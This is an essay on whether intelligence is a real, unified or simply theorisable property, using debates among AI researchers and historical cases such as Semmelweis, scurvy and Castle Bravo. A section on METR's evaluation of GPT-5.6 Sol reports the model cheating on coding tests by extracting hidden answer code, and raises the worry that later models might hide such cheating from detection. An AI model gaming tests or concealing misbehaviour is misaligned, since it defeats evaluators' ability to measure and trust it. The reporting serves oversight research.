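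Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum than fitness "realism about rationality". People who hold it tend to expect a simple, powerful theory of intelligence and a single ideal way to make decisions. Ngo doubts this mainly because every intelligence we know of, including people, animals and neural networks, is messy. He granted that people cope with problems evolution never prepared them for, which suggests that some general principle is at work. But rabbits also did very well in Australia, which was new to them, and their success doesn't make fitness any easier to put into a formula.

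A train's momentum is the sum of its carriages' momenta, but an animal's fitness is not a sum over its parts, because the value of each part depends on the others. A wolf's teeth, for example, contribute to its fitness only together with a wolf's stomach, and would make a rabbit less fit. If the value of each part of a mind depends on the other parts in the same way, nobody will be able to calculate intelligence by adding up the parts.

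By 2020 Ngo thought he had put the disagreement badly. He now said its core was how much we can learn about actual AI systems from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. He had meant only that some concepts stop making sense when people stretch them too far, not that a concept without a formula isn't real.

Some limiting cases are more informative than others. In 1824 Sadi Carnot, who still thought of heat as caloric, showed that the efficiency of the best possible heat engine depends only on the temperatures of its hot and cold sides. In modern terms the limit is 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ is the hot temperature and T₂ the cold one, both measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 450 degrees on this scale and surroundings at 300 can turn at most a third of its heat into work, whatever its design. Ecologists have a limiting case for fitness, the "Darwinian demon", which breeds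 from birth, never dies and has unlimited young. It is a reminder that real organisms face trade-offs, but it explains little about how a mouse makes them. A theory of the ideally intelligent agent could be as useful as Carnot's or as limited as the demon.

Abram Demski, a researcher who has worked at MIRI, objected to the word "realism" because tables and chairs are real even though no precise mathematical model describes them. He would separate how real a thing is from how well mathematics can model it, and he expects intelligence to be about as easy to model as fitness. He is right about the word, since Ngo's comparison is about the simplicity claim, and fitness is real and powerful without being simple.

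Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked instead whether a theory of rationality could ever be precise enough to build on. A programmer who writes "x + y" can forget about the circuits that do the adding, because they practically never fail. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, sets out Shah's case roughly as follows:

1. It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
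2. Real AI systems are two or more levels above mathematical theories of rationality.
3. Those theories will always be imprecise.

So the theories won't help much with designing safe AI. Small errors do add up quickly. If ten layers each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, all ten work at once only 35% of the time. If each works 99.99% of the time, all ten work 99.9% of the time.

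Demski answered that biologists have built on the concept of fitness, for example in the theory of why animals help their relatives. He also said that an argument for a system's safety needs only a few very likely assumptions, not an accurate model of everything. Designers of secure computers, for instance, don't usually need an exact model of the attacker.

### Does fitness really resist theory?

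Fitness is central to population genetics, the mathematical study of how genes spread. Suppose type A bacteria leave 1.1 descendants for every one that type B leaves. The ratio of A to B then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so A goes from 1% of the population to half in about 48 generations, and from half to 99% in another 48. The calculation works whether A has a tougher cell wall or a faster way to digest sugar.

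The theory of helping relatives is just as compact. William Hamilton showed in the 1960s that a gene for helping them tends to spread if

rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so the help must give a sibling more than two extra offspring for each one the helper loses.

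These are exact statements about what fitness does, but no formula would give the figure of 1.1 from the structure of a bacterium. The gene variant that causes sickle-cell disease suggests why. Two copies of the variant cause a serious illness, while one copy protects against malaria. If people with no copies leave 10% fewer children than people with one copy because of malaria, and people with two copies leave 80% fewer, the variant settles at 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11% of all copies of the gene in the population. Without malaria, the variant slowly disappears. The same equation applies in both places, but the numbers in it depend on how common malaria-carrying mosquitoes are and what medical care is available.

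Even the messy part has some regularity. Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* since 1988. The populations picked up different mutations, yet their average fitness rose along a smooth curve, and a formula fitted to the earlier generations predicted the fitness of later ones well.

Ngo's contrast is therefore partly unfair. He compares an equation for momentum with one that would calculate fitness from an organism's traits, but biologists can do a great deal without the second equation. Intelligence may be similar. Legg and Hutter's measure defines it exactly, much as "expected number of descendants" defines fitness, but neither definition lets anyone calculate the quantity from a system's parts.

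### Exact theories of messy things

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, made a similar reply. Nobody expects a short equation for the coastline of Africa, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among countless others. But we can expect a fairly simple theory of planets that explains which shapes of continent are possible. In her view, a human brain is like Africa, and the simple theory would cover all possible minds. Engineers could use it the way programmers use complexity theory, which can show that a problem is hopeless for large inputs even if it doesn't show the best way to solve small ones.

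Kosoy also argued that such a theory has to exist because intelligence is in a sense more fundamental than physics. We need rules of good reasoning to find the laws of physics. But needing these rules doesn't imply that they have a simple theory, just as needing language to state the laws of physics doesn't imply that English grammar is simple.

A critic replied to her that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better, and gave the example of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method needs eight multiplications for two 2×2 grids. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven, using combinations of the numbers that hardly anyone would guess. For two 1,024×1,024 grids, applying his method ten times over takes 7¹⁰ multiplications, about 282 million, instead of 8¹⁰, which is over a billion. Mathematicians have since found far more complicated methods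 that would be even faster on enormous grids.

Kosoy replied that either there is a best method that people can find and understand, or mathematicians can prove that methods keep getting longer without end as they get faster. There would be a theory in both cases, but in the second it would be a proof that good methods are long, which Ngo could happily accept.

In a 2010 report, Anna Salamon, Stephen Rayhawk and János Kramár asked whether *efficient* methods for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as much of physics does, or have to be a collection of special-case solutions. Without the word "efficient" the question would be too easy, because a program that tries out every possible program is simple to describe but useless in practice. Ngo excluded such brute-force approaches for the same reason he wouldn't call physics a simple description of biology. Salamon and her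 colleagues thought the answer matters for forecasting. If simple principles exist, one insight could bring human-level AI with little warning, whereas a collection of special solutions would probably grow gradually.

### Hanson's theory of betterness

Robin Hanson thinks "intelligence" is mostly a name for many separate mental abilities. His 2011 post "The Betterness Explosion" imagines someone who discovers a general theory of betterness, uses it to improve himself, then uses his better self to improve the theory, and is soon making everything around him much better. Nobody worries about this happening, because "better" is likewise only a name for countless separate improvements. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, quotes him as replying that "theories of betterness can exist, but are unlikely to add great power".

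The commenter objects that a better cup of tea, a better car and a better planet have no mechanism in common, whereas all kinds of intelligent behaviour might. This is a fair complaint about the parody, but the commenter says only that there might be a common mechanism, and Hanson's point is that nobody has shown there is one.

Economics from the Top Down's *Why ‘General Intelligence’ Doesn’t Exist* (2020) uses the same device. If a friend told you she had just taken a test of "general performance", you would want to know what she had performed. But whichever word we use, people who do well on one mental test still tend to do well on others, whereas you can't infer anything about a planet from a good cup of tea made on it.

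In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson has better evidence from the history of tools. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, not just a few key ones. Yudkowsky interprets the case differently. He thinks human brains succeeded where Engelbart failed partly because of how quickly each system's output fed back into its own improvement.

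The fact that one team ran out of money is weak evidence about minds. But Hanson's general observation is still a reasonable starting point, because most useful things improve through many small changes.

### How to tell a grab bag from a single property

One way to test Hanson's view is to count how many parts a system needs as its range of tasks grows. If intelligence is a grab bag of separate abilities, each new kind of task needs a new part, so a thousand kinds of task need roughly ten times as many parts as a hundred. If it is a single ability, the number of parts levels off, and after that the system needs only practice to handle new kinds of task.

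Douglas Lenat's Cyc project came close to testing whether intelligence could be built as a grab bag of separate facts. From 1984 its staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, such as that people stop buying things once they die. After more than thirty years Cyc had tens of millions of such statements and still couldn't hold an ordinary conversation. Language models learned most of this knowledge from text using a single training method. This counts against Hanson, who had been sympathetic to Cyc. He can reply that the models still had to learn all those separate facts, so the grab bag is still there, but in the training data instead of in statements entered by hand.

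Another test is to measure how much each improvement to a system contributes. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson calls a design "lumpy" if its quality depends on a few crucial choices. Researchers can measure lumpiness by removing a system's improvements one at a time and seeing how much worse it gets. If intelligence is a collection of unrelated abilities, almost every removal should do only a little damage, mostly to one kind of task.

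The evidence from AI is mixed. Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, for translation in 2017, and others soon found that it worked on images, speech and proteins. Improvements to teapots don't carry over to such different uses. But developers build large numbers of separate environments where models practice writing code, browsing the web or using office software, which is closer to what Hanson would predict.

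### Kinds held together by a cause

In the philosopher Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds, a kind can be real and support good predictions even if it has exceptions and no exact formula or short definition. A tiger born without stripes or claws is still a tiger, so no single feature makes an animal one. Boyd argued that the features of a kind, unlike those of an arbitrary collection, usually occur together because some cause keeps them together. He called such a group of features a homeostatic property cluster, after the processes that keep a body's temperature and chemistry steady.

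Serpico applies this to human intelligence. Two people can get the same low test score for different reasons, one because of a head injury and the other because of poor schooling, and may have few strengths in common. In his model, the test results and the mental processes behind them form the cluster, and g is the cause that holds it together. He then argues that the model may well fail, because correlations between tests can't show that g causes anything. If it doesn't, an IQ score refers to just a set of properties.

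Serpico compares the search for genes for general intelligence to a search for genes for speed in escaping from predators. We can rank animals by how fast they get away, but it would make more sense to look for genes for traits that affect speed, such as leg length. He also quotes van der Maas and two colleagues, who point out that health has no specific genes and no particular place in the body. He concludes that nobody needs to treat intelligence as a kind.

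Even if he is right, health is still real, and losing it greatly limits what a person can do. His conclusion therefore counts against the unity and simplicity claims but not the existence and power claims. Even Jensen, a leading believer in g, agreed with part of it. In *Phlogiston, Animal Magnetism, and Intelligence* (1994), he wanted psychologists to give up both the word "intelligence" and the concept, and to start from the observable differences between people's abilities.

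But Serpico gives up on the cluster too quickly. He notes himself that Boyd allowed the cause to be several things working together. If mutualism is right, the abilities help each other grow, which would hold the cluster together without g as a cause. So evidence that g is not a cause wouldn't show that intelligence is a mere set of abilities.

Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, goes further and drops the demand for a mechanism, requiring only that the cluster be stable. This makes it much easier for intelligence to qualify, but it gives up the explanation a mechanism provides. De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, argues that the disease process is a mechanism that explains why certain symptoms, responses to treatment and prospects of recovery go together. A doctor who knows the mechanism has some idea which patients will be exceptions. Without a mechanism, we can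 know that mental abilities form a stable cluster in people and still have no idea whether the same cluster will appear in a machine.

### Dennett's real patterns

In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every detail, a standard that doesn't mention causes.

Suppose a picture has 1,000 dots arranged in black and white stripes, but some dots have randomly flipped to the wrong colour. Listing every dot's colour takes 1,000 bits. We could instead describe the stripes, which we'll assume takes 50 bits, and then say which dots are wrong. The table shows roughly the fewest bits needed to identify the wrong dots.

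| Share of dots flipped | Bits to correct the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 | 131 |
| 10% | 469 | 519 |
| 25% | 811 | 861 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,050 |

The stripes are still worth mentioning when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but they have gone by the time half are. By this standard, a pattern can be real even if it is far from exact.

Among 1,000 chess players there are 499,500 possible pairs, but one rating for each player is enough to predict fairly well how any pair will do. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points in their games. Nobody needed a theory of chess skill to set up the rating system. The ratings would predict poorly if results were often circular, with Ann usually beating Ben, Ben usually beating Carl, and Carl usually beating Ann.

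AI systems' scores contain the same kind of pattern. In Ilić and Gignac's study, a single number for each language model accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in 7,092 scores. By Dennett's standard, that is a real pattern with a lot of noise.

This is a modest realism. A real pattern, like a price index, need not cause anything, so this view supports the existence claim but not the power claim. Dennett also accepted that two people can find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, with no further fact about which is right. A pluralist about intelligence could agree with nearly all of this, and Yudkowsky probably wants a stronger realism.

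### A short recipe with a long product

Machine learning seems at first to favour the simplicity claim. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into their programs, but general methods of search and learning that used more computing power eventually did better. Astral Codex Ten uses this history to argue that people who don't think of intelligence as something general build worse AI.

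The recipes can be short. A program that trains a small language model fits in a few hundred lines of code. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games. It played against itself and within hours was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs.

The lesson has exceptions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that image-recognition networks owed much of their success to an assumption people had built into them, that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton himself called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and wanted researchers to build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity.

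AlphaZero's training produced a network of many millions of numbers. In one sense these numbers have a short description, because anyone with the code, the rules of chess and a record of the random choices could produce them again. But someone would have to run the code, not just read it, to learn how AlphaZero attacks a king. A theory has to be short and also make predicting a system's behaviour much easier than running the system, as Maxwell's equations do for a radio aerial. Language models don't even have a short description of this kind, since it would have to include the vast library of text they were trained on.

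The recipe for a brain is probably short too, compared with the brain itself. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits. An adult brain has around 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections, and identifying the neuron a connection leads to takes about 36 bits. A full list of connections would be more than half a million times as long as the genome. Unless the wiring is extremely regular, genes can only set up the process that produces it, and experience has to determine much of the detail.

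Some facts about trained networks are nevertheless simple. Researchers at several laboratories have found that a language model's average error in predicting text roughly follows a formula such as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the amount of text it learned from. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from experiments. The error falls smoothly as N and D grow, but never below E. The formula is as compact as anything in population genetics, and it has a similar gap. It predicts how well a model will do on average, but not whether the model will be able to play chess.

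Occasionally the product is simple as well. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network that had learned to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. It treated each number as a rotation and combined the rotations, a method a mathematician could write down in a few lines. But clock arithmetic is itself simple, and a network that has learned contract law may have no such short description, because contract law doesn't have one either.

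## Does ignorance of how intelligence works reduce its consequences?

There may be no short theory of how a network that has learned contract law works, but a law firm can still replace its clerks with the network. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, makes a similar argument about machines far more capable than people. Its entry *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* argues that people could build such machines, and die because of them, without ever being able to define intelligence.

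### The forest fire argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A forest fire burns people who know no chemistry, so a thing can harm people who don't understand it.
2. People made fire before they understood combustion, so they can also make a thing they don't understand.
3. "Intelligence" is a label for something people have observed. In the last thirty years, 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry have gone to humans and none to chimpanzees.
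4. So people might build machines with far more of whatever this is, and the lack of a definition would not make the effects any smaller.

In the supplement, the label refers to capabilities, not to the processes that produce them. A machine that did world-class research thousands of times faster than scientists would therefore change the world even if someone showed that it was "not truly intelligent".

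Steps 1 and 2 are correct, and they extend Yudkowsky's remark about blank maps from whether a thing exists to what it does. But the alarming part of the entry is a conditional claim that a missing definition won't save anyone if machines cover the Earth with their own infrastructure and boil the oceans with waste heat. The same would be true if anything else boiled the oceans. Later chapters of the book defend the condition itself, with separate arguments about what such machines would want and be able to do.

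Fire is also a poor example of ignorance. People who knew no chemistry had still seen thousands of fires, so they knew that fire spreads with the wind, needs fuel and goes out under water. Nobody has yet watched a machine that outperforms people at everything, so people facing one would know neither how it works nor how it behaves.

### Handwashing in Vienna

In the 1840s the General Hospital in Vienna had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students, who also dissected corpses, worked in the first, and midwives, who didn't, worked in the second. Many more women died of childbed fever in the first. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician there, came to suspect that the doctors and students carried "cadaverous particles" on their hands, and he made them wash in a chlorine solution. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern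 epidemiology*, recalculated his figures for the first clinic:

| Period | Women admitted | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | 18,793 | 2,117 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847, under an assistant who rarely dissected | 1,523 | 75 | 4.9% |
| April 1847, after Semmelweis returned | 312 | 57 | 18.3% |
| June 1847 to February 1849, with handwashing | 6,189 | 122 | 2.0% |

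The middle rows support Semmelweis almost as well as the last. He dissected regularly, so the deaths fell when he was away and rose when he came back. In 1848 the two clinics had the same death rate, 1.3%.

The records have flaws. Before the handwashing began, the first clinic sometimes sent large numbers of sick women to other wards, where their deaths didn't count against it. This made the earlier figures too low, which would understate the improvement that followed. Stang and colleagues calculate that the clinic would have had to hide another 360 deaths in 1848, eight times as many as it recorded, to explain away that year's improvement.

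Handwashing worked against childbed fever about thirty years before Louis Pasteur grew the bacterium responsible from a patient's blood. But Semmelweis didn't know how often staff had to wash. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) explains that he at first blamed only matter from corpses, so the staff washed when they entered the clinic but not between patients. In the autumn of 1847 they examined a woman with an infected cancer of the womb and went straight on to other women in labour, who caught the fever and died. Semmelweis then added decaying matter from living patients to his theory and had the staff wash between examinations.

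Those deaths also made his first published results less impressive. A colleague reported an average death rate of 3.04% for the last seven months of 1847, compared with 1.27% the following year. A professor in Copenhagen named Levy objected that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's nails could not kill anyone. This would have been a sensible objection if the matter had been a poison, but it contained bacteria, which multiply, and Semmelweis didn't know he was dealing with something alive.

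Lynøe and colleagues suggest that doctors might have accepted the handwashing if its supporters had presented it as a "black box" procedure, with no hypothesis attached. But without a hypothesis, doctors could not have known to wash between patients. After Semmelweis left, his successors rejected his theory. The clinic kept up the washing in principle, but its death rate rose to 9.1% in 1854.

### How sailors lost the cure for scurvy

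In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy, as the medical history *Scurvy* recounts. Only the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered quickly. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its crews in the 1790s, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships.

Nobody knew what in the juice cured scurvy, but the acid was an obvious guess. In 1800 the naval physician Thomas Trotter, in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid*, announced that crystals of citric acid worked as well as fresh fruit. We now know that the cure is vitamin C, which pure citric acid doesn't contain. If acid were the cure, limes would work at least as well as lemons, since they are just as sour. Gillespie, in *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer*, had already asked in the 1780s for the preserved juice of "limes or lemons", as if it made no difference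 which.

From about 1860 the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from Britain's Caribbean colonies. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London tested both on guinea pigs, which also get scurvy, and found that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice. Preserved lime juice, the kind ships carried, was practically useless.

Hardly anyone noticed at first that lime juice was weak, because steamships had shortened most voyages and crews got fresh food before they fell ill. Its weakness mattered on polar expeditions. Many of the men on a British Arctic expedition of 1875–76 got scurvy, and an official committee blamed the leaders for sending out sledging parties without lime juice. *The Hospital Nursing Supplement* remarked in 1894 that, "strange to say", the salts and acids in vegetables were not enough to prevent the disease. That was good evidence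 against the acid theory, but no one had a better one. According to *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise*, scurvy was again one of the main worries when doctors planned Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, more than a century after the navy had practically eliminated it.

The lemon juice had worked without a theory, but the navy had no way to tell which changes were safe. Changing the species of fruit mattered, but a purchasing officer who thought acid was the cure would have considered it as harmless as changing the colour of the bottle. Whitehouse had the same problem with his telegraph cables.

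### The reaction missing from the Castle Bravo forecast

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers predicted a yield of five or six megatons, but it produced 15, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. They had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, a kind of hydrogen that fuses very easily. Most of the lithium was another form, lithium-7, which they had not expected to add much to the yield, but neutrons from the explosion turned it into tritium as well, according to The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon*.

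Unlike Semmelweis and the navy, who had almost no theory, these designers had one of the most successful theories in physics. They still overlooked one reaction, and their prediction was off by a factor of at least 2.5.

The scientists running the Castle Bravo test were more careful than the usual story suggests. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), reports that they had asked the designers for a maximum possible yield as well as a most likely one, and that the actual yield, 15 megatons, was within that maximum. They used the maximum to plan protection for people and the most likely yield to plan protection for equipment. Using the maximum may have saved the crews of nearby aircraft.

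About 665 people on the surrounding atolls received too much radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached them even if Bravo's yield had been as predicted, because the size of a mushroom cloud doesn't depend much on the size of the explosion. A later bomb in the series had less than half of Bravo's yield, but within ten minutes its cloud was 45 miles wide, not very different from Bravo's. A perfect theory of lithium would therefore not have protected the islanders.

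### Why ignorance doesn't favour one forecast

Bravo exceeded its predicted yield, but Koon, another bomb in the same series, fell far short of its own, according to Sonicbomb's *Operation Castle*, a hobbyist's page. Someone who said before the tests that the designers' theory was incomplete would have been right, but couldn't have inferred from this whether a given bomb would be stronger or weaker than predicted.

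Likewise, ignorance of how intelligence works is not evidence that machines can't become very powerful, or that they will destroy us.

Ignorance does affect what it is sensible to prepare for. Suppose a bomb's yield is forecast at 6 megatons, and the forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 2.5. The yield is then either 2.4 or 15 megatons. The average of the two is 8.7, well above the forecast, because multiplying by 2.5 adds more than dividing by 2.5 takes away. This assumes that errors are factors rather than fixed amounts, which seems reasonable for bombs and may or may not be for AI.

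The Castle planners' solution of protecting people against the worst case is hard to copy for AI, because nobody can calculate how bad the worst case could be for a language model. With a bomb, someone who knows how much fuel it contains can calculate the most energy it could release, even without knowing how much of the fuel will burn.

Ignorance also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that advanced machines would pursue ends no human intended, and supports it more directly than the book's other premises. If developers can't explain why a training method produces one behaviour rather than another, they have less reason to be confident that it will produce the behaviour they want. This is a reason to doubt their control over the machines, but it doesn't show that the machines' aims would be dangerous or that the machines could achieve them.

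### Measuring GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this horizon from a model's results on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day.

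GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
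| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, so the uncertainty is far greater than the error in the Bravo forecast. The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is this wide because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

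The three estimates partly measure different things. Someone who wants to use the model for programming should count a stolen answer as a failure. Someone who wants to know whether it can get out of a restricted computer should be more interested in the stealing than in the programming. METR's usual rule suits the first purpose, but it would underrate a model that was very good at breaking into things.

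None of this delayed the model's release. It was OpenAI's new flagship, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and people could use it whether or not anyone knew its time horizon. Despite the failed measurement, METR used other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

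METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so obvious, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR adds that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better, and it would be hard to tell which without knowing what happens inside the model.

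### What each claim is needed for

Arguments about the consequences of AI often move from the existence claim to conclusions that need much more.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A machine's effects don't shrink because nobody can define intelligence | Existence |
| A machine that is much better than people at solving new problems would have much more control over the world | Power, well beyond the human range |
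| A machine that improves at mathematics will also improve at strategy and persuasion | Unity, or at least strong correlations between these skills in machines |
| Engineers will be able to calculate what a system can do before they build it | Simplicity |

The forest fire example supports only the first conclusion, but that is enough to refute anyone who dismisses the dangers of AI only because the word "intelligence" is vague. Serious damage doesn't require unity, since a program that was superhuman only at breaking into computers could cause it. The catastrophe described in the supplement requires the power claim, along with premises about the machines' aims that none of the four claims provides.

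If the simplicity claim is false, AI may be more dangerous, because people could still build powerful systems by training them but would find it harder to predict what those systems will do.

### Chalmers's explosion without general intelligence

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The argument seems to depend on the unity claim, because it treats intelligence as a single quantity that keeps increasing.

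Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, shows how to do without that assumption. His version needs only two capacities, which he calls G and H:

1. People can build systems with more of some capacity G, such as programming ability, than people have.
2. Whenever a system has more G than another, the best system it can build has more G in at least the same proportion.
3. A large enough increase in G brings an increase in H, some other capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science or make weapons.

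Suppose the first system has 10% more G than its human designers. By step 2, each later system can have at least 10% more G than the one that built it, so after n generations G has grown by a factor of at least 1.1ⁿ. This exceeds a hundredfold increase by the 49th generation. H can grow more slowly than G. If H grew a hundredfold only when G grew a thousandfold, 73 generations would be enough for H to grow a hundredfold.

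This improves on Good's argument, because someone who thinks g is a statistical illusion can accept every step. But it replaces the unity claim with a claim about correlations, and Chalmers says it is an open question how well different capacities correlate. Language models' scores on different benchmarks do rise together, though that could change if machines began to design their successors for one purpose. Chalmers weakens the requirement by noting that G need not correlate with H itself, only with the ability to build systems that have H. For example, a designer need not be happy to build a happy machine.

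Even if all three steps hold, people might decide not to build such systems, or the systems might decide not to build successors. Chalmers thinks obstacles of this kind are the most likely to prevent an explosion.

Astral Codex Ten makes the idea of an intelligence explosion less mysterious by imagining a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Someone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger, and this "strength explosion" doesn't require a precise definition of strength. The post claims only that the idea is coherent, not that an intelligence explosion will happen. The steroids work only once, because the box is then empty, whereas Chalmers's argument requires a gain in intelligence at every generation, each as large as the last.

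### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to grant that general intelligence exists, but he doubts step 2. If a 10% improvement led to one of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence would keep increasing forever but never get more than about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers also discusses this possibility and thinks it may be the most serious problem with the structure of his own argument. But he finds it more likely that a 10% improvement would lead to breakthroughs and so to an even larger improvement next time. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person with not vastly less design ability designed nothing important.

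Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high for dozens of generations. A famous 1960 model of world population, for example, fitted past growth but implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer, so the example is about design ability. Chalmers can accept this by letting G be design ability. But Turing's machines designed nothing, and Chalmers would then need them to have been good designers.

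Thorstad also gives general reasons to expect slower growth, including bottlenecks, physical limits and good ideas becoming harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort increased eighteenfold.

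The last figure weakens Chalmers's argument less than it seems to. Those 43 years contained about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. If machines did the research, and each doubling increased the amount of research they could do by more than 14%, progress would speed up even though ideas were getting harder to find.

Thorstad would probably answer that better hardware adds much less to intelligence than this suggests. Chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A 200-point lead gives odds of about 3 to 1 and a 400-point lead 10 to 1, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise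 in the odds of winning. Chalmers had warned that his argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another.

The scale matters less if we measure how much useful research a machine does, because that research produces the next machine. We can't tell from the Turing example or the chess ratings whether each generation would do enough research to make the following one come faster. The 14% figure doesn't settle this either, since it comes from decades when engineers could keep making transistors smaller. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, so the next few doublings may take far more effort than the earlier ones.
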